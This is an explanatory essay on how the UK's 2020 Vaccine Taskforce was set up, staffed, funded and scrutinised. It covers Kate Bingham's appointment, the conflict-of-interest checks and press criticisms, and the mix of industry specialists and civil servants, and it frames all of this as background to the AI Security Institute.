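# The UK Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 and what the AI Security Institute took from it

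## How the Vaccine Taskforce began and how government normally buys things

The Vaccine Taskforce was a temporary unit of the British government that chose and bought Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, before anyone knew whether any would work. It sat inside the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), and Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, chaired it from May 2020. By December, according to the UK Vaccine Taskforce's end-of-year report (2020), the UK had agreements for 357 million doses of seven vaccines. The British regulator approved one of the seven, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, and public vaccination began six days later.

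In 2023 the government set up a unit to study the risks of advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. It put a technology investor in charge and said it had modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce. What the unit could copy from the taskforce is less obvious. Witnesses at the public inquiry into the pandemic described something messier than the popular account, in which outsiders succeeded in 2020 because they bypassed government departments. To follow the witnesses' evidence, readers need some idea of how a British department normally spends a large sum.

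### The ordinary route for a large purchase

The order varies a little between departments, but a big purchase usually goes like this:

1. Officials in the department that needs the thing write a business case, the document that justifies a proposed expenditure. It has to show why the spending is needed, how it compares with the alternatives, whether suppliers can offer a workable deal, what it will cost and who will manage it.
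2. A committee inside the department examines the case. At BEIS this was the Projects and Investment Committee.
3. The accounting officer, usually the department's most senior official (its permanent secretary), checks that the spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. This person answers to Parliament for the money. If a proposal fails the test, the accounting officer can go ahead only on a written order from the minister.
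4. The Treasury, the finance ministry, reviews anything above the department's delegated limit, which is the amount the department may commit on its own authority.
5. The minister decides, and officials sign a contract, normally after inviting rival bids.
6. Afterwards the National Audit Office may examine the purchase, and a committee of MPs may question the accounting officer about it.

This works well for hospital beds. Officials know what beds do, several firms make them, last year's invoices show a fair price, and a two-month delay does little harm.

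The usual business case is hard to make for a vaccine that does not yet exist. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she heard at a meeting in 2020 that a Covid-19 vaccine already in clinical trials had about a 15% chance of proving effective, and one not yet in trials 10% or less. At those odds, an honest business case for a single contract would have to forecast that the money would probably buy nothing. The purchase starts to look sensible only when officials judge several such contracts together and include the economic cost of waiting. The UK Vaccine Taskforce estimated that the pandemic cost the economy £20.8 billion a month, about four times the Taskforce's initial funding of £5.23 billion. No vaccine could have recovered the whole loss, but recovering even a modest share would have paid for the programme quickly.

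The Taskforce mostly followed the ordinary route, but moved through it faster. Alexandra Jones, the BEIS director who set the unit up, recorded in *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (2025) that every investment proposal needed a full business case and that accounting officer assessments went ahead as usual. The BEIS committee and a Treasury panel both approved the £5.23 billion, in June and July 2020. BEIS reviewed cases faster and had higher delegated limits for smaller sums, and from August a panel of four ministers took the large decisions together.

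Jones was giving evidence for a government department, which has reasons to present its spending as orderly. Bingham had no such reason, and she agrees that ministers took the large spending decisions, officials took the smaller ones, and the Business Secretary answered to Parliament for all of it. The changes still mattered. Richard Sykes, a former head of the drug company Glaxo Wellcome who reviewed the Taskforce's strategy at Bingham's request, thought it "inconceivable" that the unit could have secured its vaccines without a ring-fenced budget and a dedicated ministerial approval process.

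### Vaccines, and why they usually take ten years

A vaccine exposes the immune system to part of a germ so that the body responds faster to a later infection. The seven vaccines were of four types, which differ in how they deliver that part. Most of them targeted the "spike", the protein the coronavirus uses to enter human cells.

| Type | What the injection contains | UK orders by December 2020 |
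| --- | --- | --- |
| Adenovirus vector | A harmless carrier virus with a gene for the spike; the body's own cells then make the protein | Oxford/AstraZeneca, 100 million doses; Janssen, 30 million |
| mRNA | A short-lived genetic instruction for making the spike, inside tiny droplets of fat | Pfizer/BioNTech, 40 million; Moderna, 7 million |
| Protein with adjuvant | The protein itself, plus a substance (the adjuvant) that strengthens the immune response | Novavax, 60 million; GSK/Sanofi, 60 million |
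| Whole inactivated virus | Complete coronavirus particles that can no longer reproduce | Valneva, 60 million |

Protein and inactivated vaccines had a long safety record, but the Taskforce expected them to arrive later. Adenovirus and mRNA vaccines were further along in trials but had almost no safety record. Bingham told the Inquiry that, as of May 2020, no regulator had approved a vaccine of either type for any disease. By December the Taskforce could list one precedent, an Ebola vaccine that used the same carrier virus as Janssen's.

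In the preclinical stage, developers test a candidate vaccine in the laboratory and in animals. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for harm and find a dose. In phase 2 they give it to hundreds of people to see whether the immune system responds. In phase 3, the expensive stage, tens of thousands of volunteers receive either the vaccine or a dummy injection, and the researchers wait until enough of them have caught the disease to compare the groups. If the groups are the same size and 10 vaccinated people fall ill compared with 100 in the other group, the efficacy is 90%. The developer then sends all the data to a regulator, which in Britain is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

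The usual figure for all this is ten years, but it is a rough one. *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, by the inquiry's chair, Hallett, gives 10 to 20 years. In the Taskforce's own report, Sykes gave a minimum of ten years and Bingham gave a maximum of ten.

Much of that time is spent limiting financial losses. Most candidates fail, so a company waits for each result before it pays for the next step, and it builds no factory until late. The *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (DSIT, which took over BEIS's science work in 2023) cites a study of vaccines for viral infections, in which a candidate entering phase 2 had a 10% chance of being licensed within ten years. A developer can save years by overlapping the steps and manufacturing doses during the trials, but then somebody has to accept losing the money if the trials fail. This is called at-risk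 funding. Bingham told Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, that without it Britain would have no doses ready on the day the regulator approved a vaccine.

### From an email to a unit in BEIS

Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, started the Taskforce. He was an unusual senior official because he was a doctor and had led research and development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Vaccines were not part of his formal job. Jones and DSIT both stressed this to the inquiry and warned that the next chief scientist may know nothing about medicine.

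On 22 January 2020 Vallance raised the possibility of an mRNA vaccine in an email to Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research. By 27 January he had brought the main research funders together. They noted in their minutes that mRNA was probably the quickest option but was unproven and "not an area of UK strength". In February Steve Bates, who headed the BioIndustry Association, the biotechnology trade body, offered the industry's help. The association surveyed British manufacturers, and the results, received on 3 March, showed that the country lacked the capacity to make mRNA vaccines. Meanwhile the government approved a £30 million fund at the request of Vallance and the Chief Medical Officer, and some of it went to the vaccine group at Oxford.

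Until March, the Department of Health and Social Care led on vaccines while also handling much of the rest of the pandemic response. Vallance and others worried that it was giving vaccines too little attention. Jones recounts that Vallance also thought the department was poorly suited to the job because it was used to buying and distributing vaccines that already existed. For a Covid-19 vaccine, someone also had to manage research, trials and factory scale-up, which required a dedicated team.

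On 24 March he messaged Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, on WhatsApp to ask for support for a vaccine taskforce. "It can't all just sit in DHSC [the health department]," he wrote. Cummings agreed at once. Vallance replied that the Treasury was supportive and that he was speaking to the health department's permanent secretary. The next day the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, agreed that BEIS should lead, because the health department was under great strain and BEIS had links to the life sciences industry. Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he spoke to Vallance about it on 26 March.

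This doesn't fit the popular account well. The founder did move the work out of the department responsible for it, but he was talking to that department's top official as he did so, and within about a day he had the support of the Treasury and the Cabinet Secretary. Industry also played a part. Three days before the message to Cummings, Bates had asked Vallance whether a manufacturing taskforce assembled by Bates's association could be connected to central government. The wider idea of a unit covering everything from research to purchase seems to have been Vallance's.

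The design was also older than the pandemic. Jones sent Vallance an outline on 27 March and says that a review of government science he had led in 2019 informed the model. DSIT points more exactly to a four-page paper, the Council for Science and Technology's *Principles for running a successful mission* (2018), which it describes as part of that review, although the paper carries the date October 2018. The council advises the Prime Minister, and it wrote the paper with Vallance's office. The seven principles come down to this:

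- one accountable leader, whose only job is the mission and who reports directly to ministers;
- a small full-time team from several departments, with outside experts where necessary;
- attention to the whole system around the problem before settling on a solution;
- ring-fenced money, and freedom to try new ways of buying;
- simple governance, with few decision points and room to take risks between them;
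- a delivery plan that allows for failure and rewards a quick decision to stop;
- access to outside expertise, including an advisory board that can challenge the team.

This advice from officials and scientists already contained much of what people later praised as the Taskforce's private-sector style. But the council imagined a core team of 8 to 10 people and a leader whom the lead department's permanent secretary would appoint. The Taskforce grew to more than 150 people, and the Prime Minister chose its chair, who reported to him.

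In April the new unit was little more than two boards. Jones led the Programme Board, which brought together senior officials from across government. Vallance chaired the expert advisory board, which first met on 3 April and then spoke to the BEIS team by video every two weeks. Its members included Richard Hatchett of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research; Sarah Gilbert, who was developing Oxford's vaccine; June Raine, the head of the MHRA; and Bingham. It was unusual to involve the regulator so early, and DSIT thinks it proved important. Including a vaccine developer was more awkward. Jones notes that members with leading roles on candidate vaccines did not later join the Taskforce, which reduced the risk of conflicts of interest and was partly meant to let them get on with their vaccine work.

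The advisers had no power to make decisions, and the officials who had some knew little about the subject. Bingham told the Inquiry that the small BEIS team had little expertise in pharmaceuticals and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Jones, whose team it was, judged it less harshly but also concluded that it needed more leadership and more in-house specialists. The lack of expertise began to matter in late April. On the 25th, Bingham complained to Vallance that universities were negotiating their own manufacturing deals without people who understood such work, and she proposed a central body to do the contracting. Some of the universities' prospective partners planned to make the vaccines abroad, where a government could block exports until its own population had enough. According to Jones, this exchange pushed the Taskforce towards the form it took in May, with a chair and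 a staff of civil servants and outsiders.

### One objective or three

When Johnson appointed Bingham, he gave the Taskforce three goals: to secure vaccines for the UK as quickly as possible, to provide for their international distribution, and to prepare the country for future pandemics, partly by building up its vaccine industry. He also told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it". She answered that her task was to find one that was safe and effective, wherever it came from.

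DSIT gives a different account. It says the Taskforce began with a "single, straightforward objective", to have a vaccine for the relevant part of the population by the end of 2020 if possible, and it counts this clear, measurable aim among the reasons for success. The two accounts can both be true, since DSIT is describing the unit before Bingham took over. But it is doubtful that the single objective explains what followed, because the Taskforce did nearly all its buying under three goals. Bingham's own targets, written in June, set the first half of 2021 as the date for protecting the highest-priority groups, well after DSIT's deadline. The unit did keep its scope narrow, however. A separate taskforce in the health department handled treatments for people already ill, apart from some work on antibodies for patients whom vaccines might not protect.

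Sources also disagree about when the Taskforce began. Bingham says March 2020, when Vallance won agreement for it. The Taskforce's own report gives April, when the boards started work and Sharma announced the unit to the public. Jones even refers in passing to its "formal establishment around May", by which she seems to mean the arrival of the new leadership. The main dates are these:

- 22 January 2020: Vallance raises mRNA vaccines in an email to Farrar.
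- 27 January: research funders discuss vaccine options.
- 24 March: Vallance asks Cummings to support a taskforce.
- 25 March: the Cabinet Secretary agrees that BEIS will lead.
- 1 April: the Programme Board begins work.
- 3 April: the expert advisory board holds its first formal meeting.
- 17 April: Sharma announces the Taskforce.
- 5 May: Johnson chooses Bingham as chair; the appointment becomes official on 16 May.
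- June and July: BEIS and the Treasury approve £5.23 billion.
- 2 December: the MHRA approves the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine.
- 8 December: Margaret Keenan becomes the first person in the world to receive it outside a clinical trial.

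## The appointment of a venture capitalist as chair

On 5 May 2020 Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, asked Bingham on the Prime Minister's behalf to chair, full time, a reorganised Taskforce led by industry experts. Bingham (2025) says in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that the offer surprised her. She consulted her family and several experts, including Vallance, and told Hancock the next day that she would accept on five conditions. She gave her reason for each condition in oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

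| Condition | Her reason | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear mandate and a direct reporting line to the Prime Minister | The business and health departments were at odds, and she expected ministers and officials to interfere | Granted |
| A place inside BEIS, with rapid decisions | The work was commercial, and she thought government "incredibly slow" | Granted |
| A dedicated budget with timelines | Going back to the Treasury for each contract would take too long | Granted, after a delay |
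| A six-month term | Her firm had just raised a new fund that depended on her | Extended by a month |
| Her approval of all communications in advance | She feared leaks | Weak in practice |

Mark Sedwill, the Cabinet Secretary, sent her a letter on 15 May that largely reflected these terms, and the government announced the appointment the next day. The post was unpaid. Bloomberg's *Biotech Venture Capitalist Picked to Run U.K. Vaccine Taskforce* (2020) reported that Britain had by then committed £250 million to finding a vaccine, about a twentieth of what the Taskforce would receive that summer.

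Bingham's demands for a clear mandate, a dedicated budget and rapid decisions matched the Council for Science and Technology's advice of 2018. Her condition that she work inside a department, BEIS, is hard to reconcile with the story of an outsider who went around the departments. She wanted protection from interference, but also officials who could turn a recommendation into a contract.

The six-month limit on Bingham's term as chair came from her firm. Investors choose a venture fund partly for the people who will pick its investments, and they usually name those people in the fund agreement. Bingham was a "key person" in the firm's new fund, so investors could have suspended the fund if she stayed away too long. She was therefore certain to leave the Taskforce at about the time its first vaccine might arrive.

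Neither the budget nor communications went quite as Bingham had wanted. According to Jones, a Treasury panel approved the money in July, but Bingham dates the Treasury's endorsement to September and calls it too slow, although she accepts that the delay did not hold up the work. The Prime Minister had given her authority over the vaccine programme, but she told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that BEIS and his press office each had to approve every interview and article, and that the opportunity had often passed by the time they did.

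### Who chose her

The government held no open competition. Bingham understands that officials reviewed a broad list of names, including hers, and believes that Johnson largely made the decision himself, though she says she doesn't know exactly how it happened. DSIT instead says that Jones led the Whitehall team and "appointed the initial taskforce", and that the key appointments included Bingham, Ian McCubbin, a specialist in drug manufacturing, and Nick Elliott, a former army officer who became the Taskforce's director general.

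Bingham's version fits the other known facts better. The Health Secretary, who had no authority over BEIS, made her the offer in the Prime Minister's name, and the letter came from the Cabinet Secretary. Bingham also says that Sedwill chose Elliott and that she asked McCubbin to join the leadership group herself. If so, Jones's team recruited none of the three. DSIT may be confusing two events. Bingham understands that Jones put her name forward for the advisory board in the spring, with Vallance's approval. That was a much smaller appointment, but it probably helped to put her on the list for chair.

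If Johnson did choose Bingham, he already knew her. They had been at university together, his sister Rachel had been in Bingham's year at school, and Rachel is married to a cousin of Bingham's mother. Bingham says her path and Johnson's had crossed but that she would not call the relationship very close. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Conservative MP and a Treasury minister. None of this shows that she was the wrong choice, and an open competition during a pandemic might have taken weeks. But even a short competition would have produced a record of who else the government considered and why it preferred her. Without that record, ministers could answer the later charge of favouritism only by pointing to her qualifications.

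### What a biotech investor does

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension schemes, large companies and public bodies, and uses it to buy shares in young businesses. In biotechnology, the business may be little more than a laboratory result and the scientists who obtained it. The venture capitalist studies the data, often with specialist help, and judges whether the idea could become a medicine. If she thinks it could, she helps to find managers, usually joins the board, and releases the money in stages as results come in. Most of these companies fail, so the profit comes from the few that succeed, typically when a large drug company buys them. The firm earns an annual fee for managing the fund and takes a share of any profit.

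Bingham had been a venture capitalist since 1991. She had a first-class degree in biochemistry from Oxford and a business degree from Harvard, and she was a managing partner of SV Health Investors, which works in Britain and the United States. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dame Kate Bingham DBE HonFREng FMedSci* credits her investments over 30 years with 21 new drugs.

Much of Kate Bingham's experience as an investor carried over to the Taskforce. In spring 2020, officials and ministers tended to talk as though a vaccine would arrive, and she thought scientists in the media had encouraged them. She had spent her career working with products that mostly failed, so she was used to a 15% chance of success. She says the Taskforce's portfolio followed the method she used as an investor. She was also used to building a team around an uncertain project at short notice. Clive Dix, who volunteered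 in early May to be her deputy, had run two companies that she had backed.

Bingham's field was treatments for people who are already ill, not vaccines, and she told the inquiry that she had never been involved in venture investments in preventive vaccines. This made it easier to clear her of conflicts of interest, but she depended on others to judge each candidate vaccine in detail. She was able to find the right people to do this and recognise when their answers were good enough to act on.

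Bingham also lacked the spending power she had at SV, where she sat on every investment committee for the biotech funds, according to the University of Oxford Department of Biochemistry's *Alumna of the Department as head of the Vaccines Task Force*. At the Taskforce she could only recommend investments. Investors in a biotech fund accept the risk of losses because they expect a large return if it succeeds, but taxpayers had not agreed to that risk, and an official who lost their money on a failed vaccine could expect to explain it to a committee of MPs. Bingham regarded the resulting caution as a defect of Whitehall. Some of it surely was, but a department cannot treat its losses as a private fund does.

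### The same contacts as an asset and a conflict

She also knew the companies. Her statement to the inquiry describes earlier dealings with most of the large suppliers whose vaccines the Taskforce ordered.

| Company | Earlier dealings with Bingham or SV | Her contact in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer | Founding investor in SV's Dementia Discovery Fund; regular co-investor; bought companies from SV | "A large number", by her account |
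| BioNTech | She had backed one of its executives at a previous company | That executive, Sean Marett |
| Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson) | Parent company bought a respiratory business from her in 2010, often invested alongside SV and agreed to invest in the dementia fund | Paul Stoffels, the parent company's chief scientific officer |
| AstraZeneca | Bought KuDos, which invented the cancer drug olaparib, from SV in 2006 | Mene Pangalos, a head of research and development |
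| GSK | Founding investor in the dementia fund; source of two companies that she helped to create | Various executives |

This was valuable in 2020 because Britain was a small customer, and the United States and the European Union would soon be bidding for the same doses. Bingham had once backed Marett financially, so she could contact him at BioNTech in May, sooner than a civil servant could have found the right person to call. Dix's team found Pfizer and BioNTech accessible and candid about their plans. Moderna, with which Bingham mentions no such history, was reluctant to answer questions about manufacturing and seemed to offer its terms on a "take it or leave it" basis. That history may not explain much of the contrast, since Moderna already had heavy backing from the American government and may simply have needed Britain less.

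But her living also depended partly on these people. Three of the seven vaccines came wholly or partly from companies that had invested, or promised to invest, in a fund that SV managed. Large drug companies are also the natural buyers of the businesses SV builds. An investor who expects to return to that trade in six months has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but the government needed someone who would bargain with them over price, delivery and liability.

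The division of work was a partial safeguard, since civil servants negotiated the contracts and ministers approved them. But Bingham's side of the Taskforce decided which candidates to recommend and outlined each deal before the negotiators joined, so she had influence early, when it mattered most. I know of no evidence in her statement or in the press reports that a past deal decided a choice, and there were good scientific reasons to want each of the companies in the table. A less obvious risk is that people trust firms they know. Bingham's team considered GSK and Sanofi, the two largest vaccine companies in the world, a reliable reserve, but their vaccine was badly delayed. She calls the assumption mistaken, though plenty of people with no ties to either company would have made it too.

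Vallance had known Bingham since 2006, when he was at GSK, and was a founding member of the scientific advisory board of the dementia fund, which the Department of Health had helped to create. The government wanted somebody with current relationships in the industry, and any such person would also have interests in it. The government could only identify those interests and decide which to restrict.

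### The checks and the restrictions

Officials did this in the ten days between Hancock's approach and Sedwill's letter. Karen Perry of the health department went through Bingham's activities in companies and in SV's funds, and the Cabinet Office signed off the result. Bingham also completed a detailed declaration for BEIS, which she updated while she was chair. She calls the process "thorough and impressive". It led to several changes:

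- She left the board of Alchemab, a company that develops antibodies, and an advisory board for companies formed out of Oxford University, partly to free up her time.
- SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was at the Taskforce.
- SV also managed International Biotechnology Trust, whose shares the public could buy on the stock exchange. The trust stopped both buying and selling vaccine investments during 2020 and for 12 months after she left.

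The rule for the trust was the strictest because the trust dealt in listed shares, whose price could jump on news of a government order. Stopping sales as well as purchases prevented the trust from acting on anything she had learned, and the extra year presumably gave her knowledge time to go out of date. The rule put the trust at a disadvantage, because investors judged it against an index of biotech shares. Vaccine makers were a large part of that index, and their prices soared while the trust could not adjust its holdings.

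These were real restrictions on what SV could buy but, as Bingham describes them, they did not cover the vaccine companies' commercial ties to SV. They applied to vaccines, although the Taskforce also worked on antibodies. Bingham also remained a managing partner. Diversity UK's *Kate Bingham to chair UK Vaccine Taskforce* reproduces part of the government's announcement, which described her as "temporarily stepping back" from her full-time role. Most of what the newspapers found in November concerned one of these gaps.

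### The criticisms of November 2020

The Times reported that Bingham had not publicly declared that she managed investments in two companies working on coronavirus drugs. Pharmafile's *Head of UK's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce faces questions over biotech fund* (2020) named them as Alchemab and Adimab, which had both been involved in developing antibody treatments. She had said that SV did not invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies, which was consistent with these holdings only because antibodies are not vaccines. According to NHS For Sale, a campaign website that summarised the Times report, she had called July the "perfect time" to launch a fund with a stake in one such company.

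She had left Alchemab's board before she started and had declared her interests to officials, so this was mainly a failure to tell the public. The Taskforce favoured AstraZeneca's long-acting antibody, which the government never bought, and there is no sign that SV's companies gained anything. But the rule would have been better if it had matched the Taskforce's remit.

In July, Bingham's firm, SV, announced that British Patient Capital, an investment body funded entirely by the government, would put $65 million (£49 million) into SV's Impact Medicine Fund. Stewart (2020) reported in the Guardian article *Vaccine taskforce chief may benefit from £49m UK investment* that SV had earned at least £1.9 million in fees from the fund in 2019. She also inferred from the firm's accounts that Bingham received a share of its profits each year and so might benefit if the fund did well. Rachel Reeves,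 then Labour's shadow Cabinet Office minister, demanded to know how the government had managed the conflict of interest.

BEIS, which oversaw both the investment body and the Taskforce, replied that Bingham had declared her interest and that "appropriate mitigations are in place", but did not say what they were. The investment had no direct connection with vaccine purchases, and it takes years to know whether a fund of this kind has made money. British Patient Capital gave ordinary commercial reasons for investing, chiefly the strength of SV's British team and its access to promising companies. But it also mentioned her appointment to the Taskforce in its announcement and called her "uniquely qualified for the role". This was careless at best, because it encouraged readers to treat an unpaid public post as a point in favour of a private fund.

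Bingham's husband, Jesse Norman, was Financial Secretary to the Treasury, which had to approve the Taskforce's budget. Bingham's answer is that she is not and never has been political. It is more useful to know that the Treasury minister on the panel that approved the Taskforce's large contracts was Steve Barclay, the Chief Secretary, and not her husband. She also complained that the Treasury was slow over the budget, which doesn't suggest special treatment. The marriage was damaging mainly in combination with other accusations of favouritism. The government was already facing such accusations over protective equipment when Reeves placed the appointment in a "string of government appointments and contracts handed to friends".

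The Sunday Times obtained leaked documents about a public relations contract with a firm called Admiral Associates. East Devon Watch's *Vaccine tsar Kate Bingham runs up £670,000 PR bill* (2020), a local site's copy of the newspaper's report, puts the total at £670,000, while Stewart, citing the same leak, puts it at more than £500,000. Both present the spending as Bingham's own.

In Bingham's longer account, the Taskforce needed hundreds of thousands of people to join an NHS register of volunteers for vaccine trials, and the BEIS press office told her it lacked the capabilities for a recruitment campaign. Jonathan Sheffield, a former head of the NHS clinical research network, recommended Admiral, which was already working with the national body for health research. Bingham spoke to Admiral's chief executive and referred her to Elliott, whose officials arranged the contract. She says she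 had no earlier relationship with the firm and no control over the budget. So she did start the process, but civil servants approved the contract and signed it. More than 500,000 people had joined the register by mid-2021, and nearly 50,000 took part in trials. It is impossible to tell how many of them Admiral recruited. The Cabinet Office had blocked the paid advertising, so the campaign relied on interviews and articles, many of them by Bingham, which probably made her a more visible target.

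Potentially the most serious charge concerned a talk Bingham gave at an online conference for American investors, which cost $200 a head. The Sunday Times obtained a video and reported that she had shown a detailed list of vaccines that the government was watching and might buy. "We haven't necessarily signed contracts with all of them so far," she reportedly said. "But they're all in our sights." Publicly traded companies owned or funded several of the vaccines, so a hint about orders could have been worth money to someone in the audience.

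She told a parliamentary committee that the report was "nonsense" and "irresponsible". She said that she had relied on public information and "said little that expert delegates at the conference could not deduce themselves". The second defence is weaker than the first, since "little" leaves open the possibility that she told them something they could not have deduced, and expert investors would pay for confirmation of what they had. Her permission to speak was also disputed. Ministers had not approved her appearance, but she said that BEIS officials had, and the department confirmed that speaking at conferences was part of her job.

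Labour asked Simon Case, who had succeeded Sedwill as Cabinet Secretary, to investigate the talk. When reporters asked whether Johnson still had full confidence in Bingham, his spokesman said yes and pointed to agreements for 350 million doses of six vaccines. This was a good defence of her results, but it didn't address her conduct, which the reporters were asking about. Alistair Graham, a former chairman of the committee that advises on standards in public life, had objected more generally to appointees keeping their private posts, asking, "Whose interests does she serve?"

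The public inquiry returned to the conflict checks in January 2025, when its lead counsel described them to Bingham as "quite a robust conflict of interest process". She agreed with his summary, but it was a remark in a question, not a finding. The criticisms did not end her appointment. She and Johnson had agreed to extend her term, and she left in December 2020, a month after it was originally due to finish.

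## The industry specialists and civil servants who staffed it

Bingham was not a vaccine specialist and had no power to sign contracts, so she depended on the Steering Group, a leadership team that she and Nick Elliott, the director general, put together in May 2020. By Bingham's account, she recruited the people from industry, and Elliott recruited the officials who would deal with the rest of government and make sure everything the Taskforce did was lawful and followed procedure.

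By the end of the year the group had eleven members:

| Member | Task | Background | Position while serving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kate Bingham | Chair; strategy | Biotechnology investor | Unpaid appointee, still a partner at SV |
| Clive Dix | Selecting vaccines | Former research director at Glaxo; biotech chief executive | Secondee from C4X Discovery, a drug discovery company |
| Ian McCubbin | Manufacturing | Former senior vice-president for manufacturing at GSK | Adviser, terms unclear |
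| Steve Bates | Links with industry; future pandemics | Trade body leader | Chief executive of the BioIndustry Association, terms unclear |
| Divya Chadha Manek | Clinical trials | Worked with drug companies running trials in Britain | Employee of the National Institute for Health Research, a public research funder |
| Nick Elliott | Director general | Army, Network Rail, defence procurement | Civil servant |
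| Maddy McTernan | Contracts | Former investment banker | Official from UK Government Investments, a state-owned company |
| Ruth Todd | Delivery and security | Had run factories; worked with Elliott at the Ministry of Defence | Civil servant |
| Tim Colley | Dealings with other countries | Former diplomat | Civil servant |
| Dan Osgood | BEIS staff and business cases | Senior BEIS official | Civil servant |
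| Jonathan Van-Tam | Clinical advice; link to the health department | Public health doctor | Deputy Chief Medical Officer |

Eight of them were in place by 25 May, nine days after the government announced Bingham's appointment, according to a membership list reproduced in *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD* (Dix, 2025). They met by video from eight to ten on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings. Other departments joined on Mondays, and on Fridays the group reviewed progress and set priorities. The group had few subcommittees. Each member had one clear task and could hire the people needed for it.

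A typical purchase moved back and forth between the industry specialists and the civil servants. Dix's team assessed a vaccine, and he and Bingham outlined a deal with the company. McTernan then negotiated the legal terms, helped by a small team and outside lawyers, mainly from Clifford Chance. Meanwhile, McCubbin and Chadha Manek worked out what practical help Britain could offer, such as factory capacity or trial volunteers, and Elliott took the business case through the department.

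Some of the officials' work was invisible but necessary. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) notes that buying vaccines legally requires a licence and qualified staff. Public Health England had both because it ran the country's other vaccination programmes. BEIS had never needed them, and industry experience could not replace them, so Public Health England had to help the Taskforce get a licence. In November, Todd insisted on rehearsing the whole supply chain with pizza boxes the size of Pfizer's containers, so that any gaps would show up before real vaccine was shipped.

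The group had less expertise in giving vaccinations. After the reorganisation in June, Public Health England complained that nobody on the Taskforce's senior boards had operational experience of this. NHS England told the auditors that the Taskforce had consulted it regularly, but neither body had regular senior representation on the Programme Board until September. Cabinet Office officials had been inviting Bingham's senior people to meetings about the roll-out since May. She thought this a distraction, because the Taskforce had not yet chosen any vaccines and would not be giving the injections. Her objection was reasonable in May, but Pfizer's vaccine came in packs of 975 doses that had to stay below −60°C, and people with operational experience would have been useful for understanding what this meant for care homes.

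### Who was a secondee

Of the eleven, only Dix was clearly a secondee in the strict sense, someone whose employer lends them to government and expects them back, although people often describe the Taskforce's outsiders as industry secondees. Even his arrangement was unusual, because he worked full time while C4X, where he was executive chairman, invoiced the government for three days a week. He was unpaid when he later succeeded Bingham as chair. Bingham was a volunteer with a job to return to, McCubbin had left GSK, and Bates went on running his trade body. The other seven already worked for the state.

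Four of the eleven came from the private sector, if a trade body counts. That is fewer than the popular account would suggest, but employment status is a poor guide to their expertise. Among the officials, McTernan had been a senior investment banker and Todd had run factories. DSIT similarly credits the Taskforce's success to specialists from both inside and outside government. Elliott's half of the team was also unusual, and a department that copied only the outsiders would have missed that.

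The staff below the leadership were a similar mixture. The National Audit Office counted 201.7 full-time-equivalent staff in December 2020 (two half-time people count as one), of whom 79.9, or about 40%, came from outside the civil service. The UK Vaccine Taskforce also put its staff at just over 200 and described them as civil servants, military personnel, industry secondees and contractors. Bingham's figure of "more than 150" is lower but compatible with both counts.

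Industry advisers introduced some recruits. The Taskforce found others through the government's standing agreements with consultancy firms, offering secondments or short placements to consultants with health experience. So even a genuine secondee might have come from a consultancy rather than a vaccine company.

Running the Taskforce cost little compared with the vaccines. It expected to spend £91 million on running costs up to the financial year 2022–23, about 1.5% of the £6.2 billion that BEIS planned to invest over the same period. It reserved £13 million a year for legal and professional services. If that applied in all three financial years, it would come to £39 million and leave £52 million for staff, temporary workers and consultants. The auditors grouped these three costs together, so their figures don't show how much went on consultants and contractors.

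### The consultancy that Bingham displaced

When Bingham started in May, she found that BEIS officials had already asked a well-known management consultancy to survey the vaccines in development and recommend which to buy. She doesn't name the firm, but says it had no specialist knowledge of how to discover, develop or manufacture vaccines. She told Elliott that the government could not outsource it to people without the right expertise and relationships. Dix's team did the work instead.

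Officials had probably hired the firm because they were few, had no specialists, and could engage a consultancy quickly. A competent consultancy could also have done part of the job. Dix himself bought in the list of candidates from a British data company that kept a database of every vaccine in development.

The developers' claims were hard to judge. In April, for example, the provisional agreement for the Oxford vaccine proposed delivering 30 million doses in September. That forecast relied on the yields of small laboratory batches. Cells grow differently in an industrial tank, and by June it was clear that the yields would be far lower. Someone who has scaled up a vaccine before will ask about this at the first meeting. Dix recruited people with that kind of experience within weeks. One of them, Giovanni Della Cioppa, had run clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis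 and GSK in Italy, so he knew what regulators would want to see from a trial.

No one can know what the displaced firm would have recommended, but the closest comparison is the review of a vaccine that Imperial College London was developing. The government had agreed to fund the vaccine before Dix arrived. His team reviewed it in June and advised withdrawing the money because Imperial had no multinational partner and no proper supply chain. Todd's office then asked another consultancy, Newton, to check the team's work. Dix says the consultants lacked expertise in the life sciences and took six more months to reach the same conclusion. The vaccine eventually failed in clinical trials.

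This is Dix's account of a challenge to his own work, and he says he never learned the reason for it. Wanting a second opinion before stopping a project at a leading British university was understandable, particularly when the first came from a few people the department had only just met. But a second opinion was only useful if the reviewers knew enough to find a mistake. By his account they didn't, and the review delayed a decision his team had already got right by six months.

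### Conflict rules for the members

Bingham believes that everyone in the Taskforce went through the same conflict review as she did, and says that nobody was involved with a Covid-19 vaccine company. This was stricter than the practice in early spring. Dix recalls that when the government first backed the Oxford and Imperial vaccines, the expert advisory board included Mene Pangalos of AstraZeneca and Robin Shattock, who was developing the Imperial vaccine.

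Todd's office vetted the newcomers, and BEIS's personnel department shared a register of interests with the Taskforce's project office every week. By December, 38 people, nearly a fifth of the staff, had registered at least one conflict. The National Audit Office reported the number but didn't describe the interests, which could have been shareholdings, outside jobs or family connections. The press doesn't seem to have given any steering group member's shares the kind of attention it gave Bingham's fund, but that is weak evidence about what members owned.

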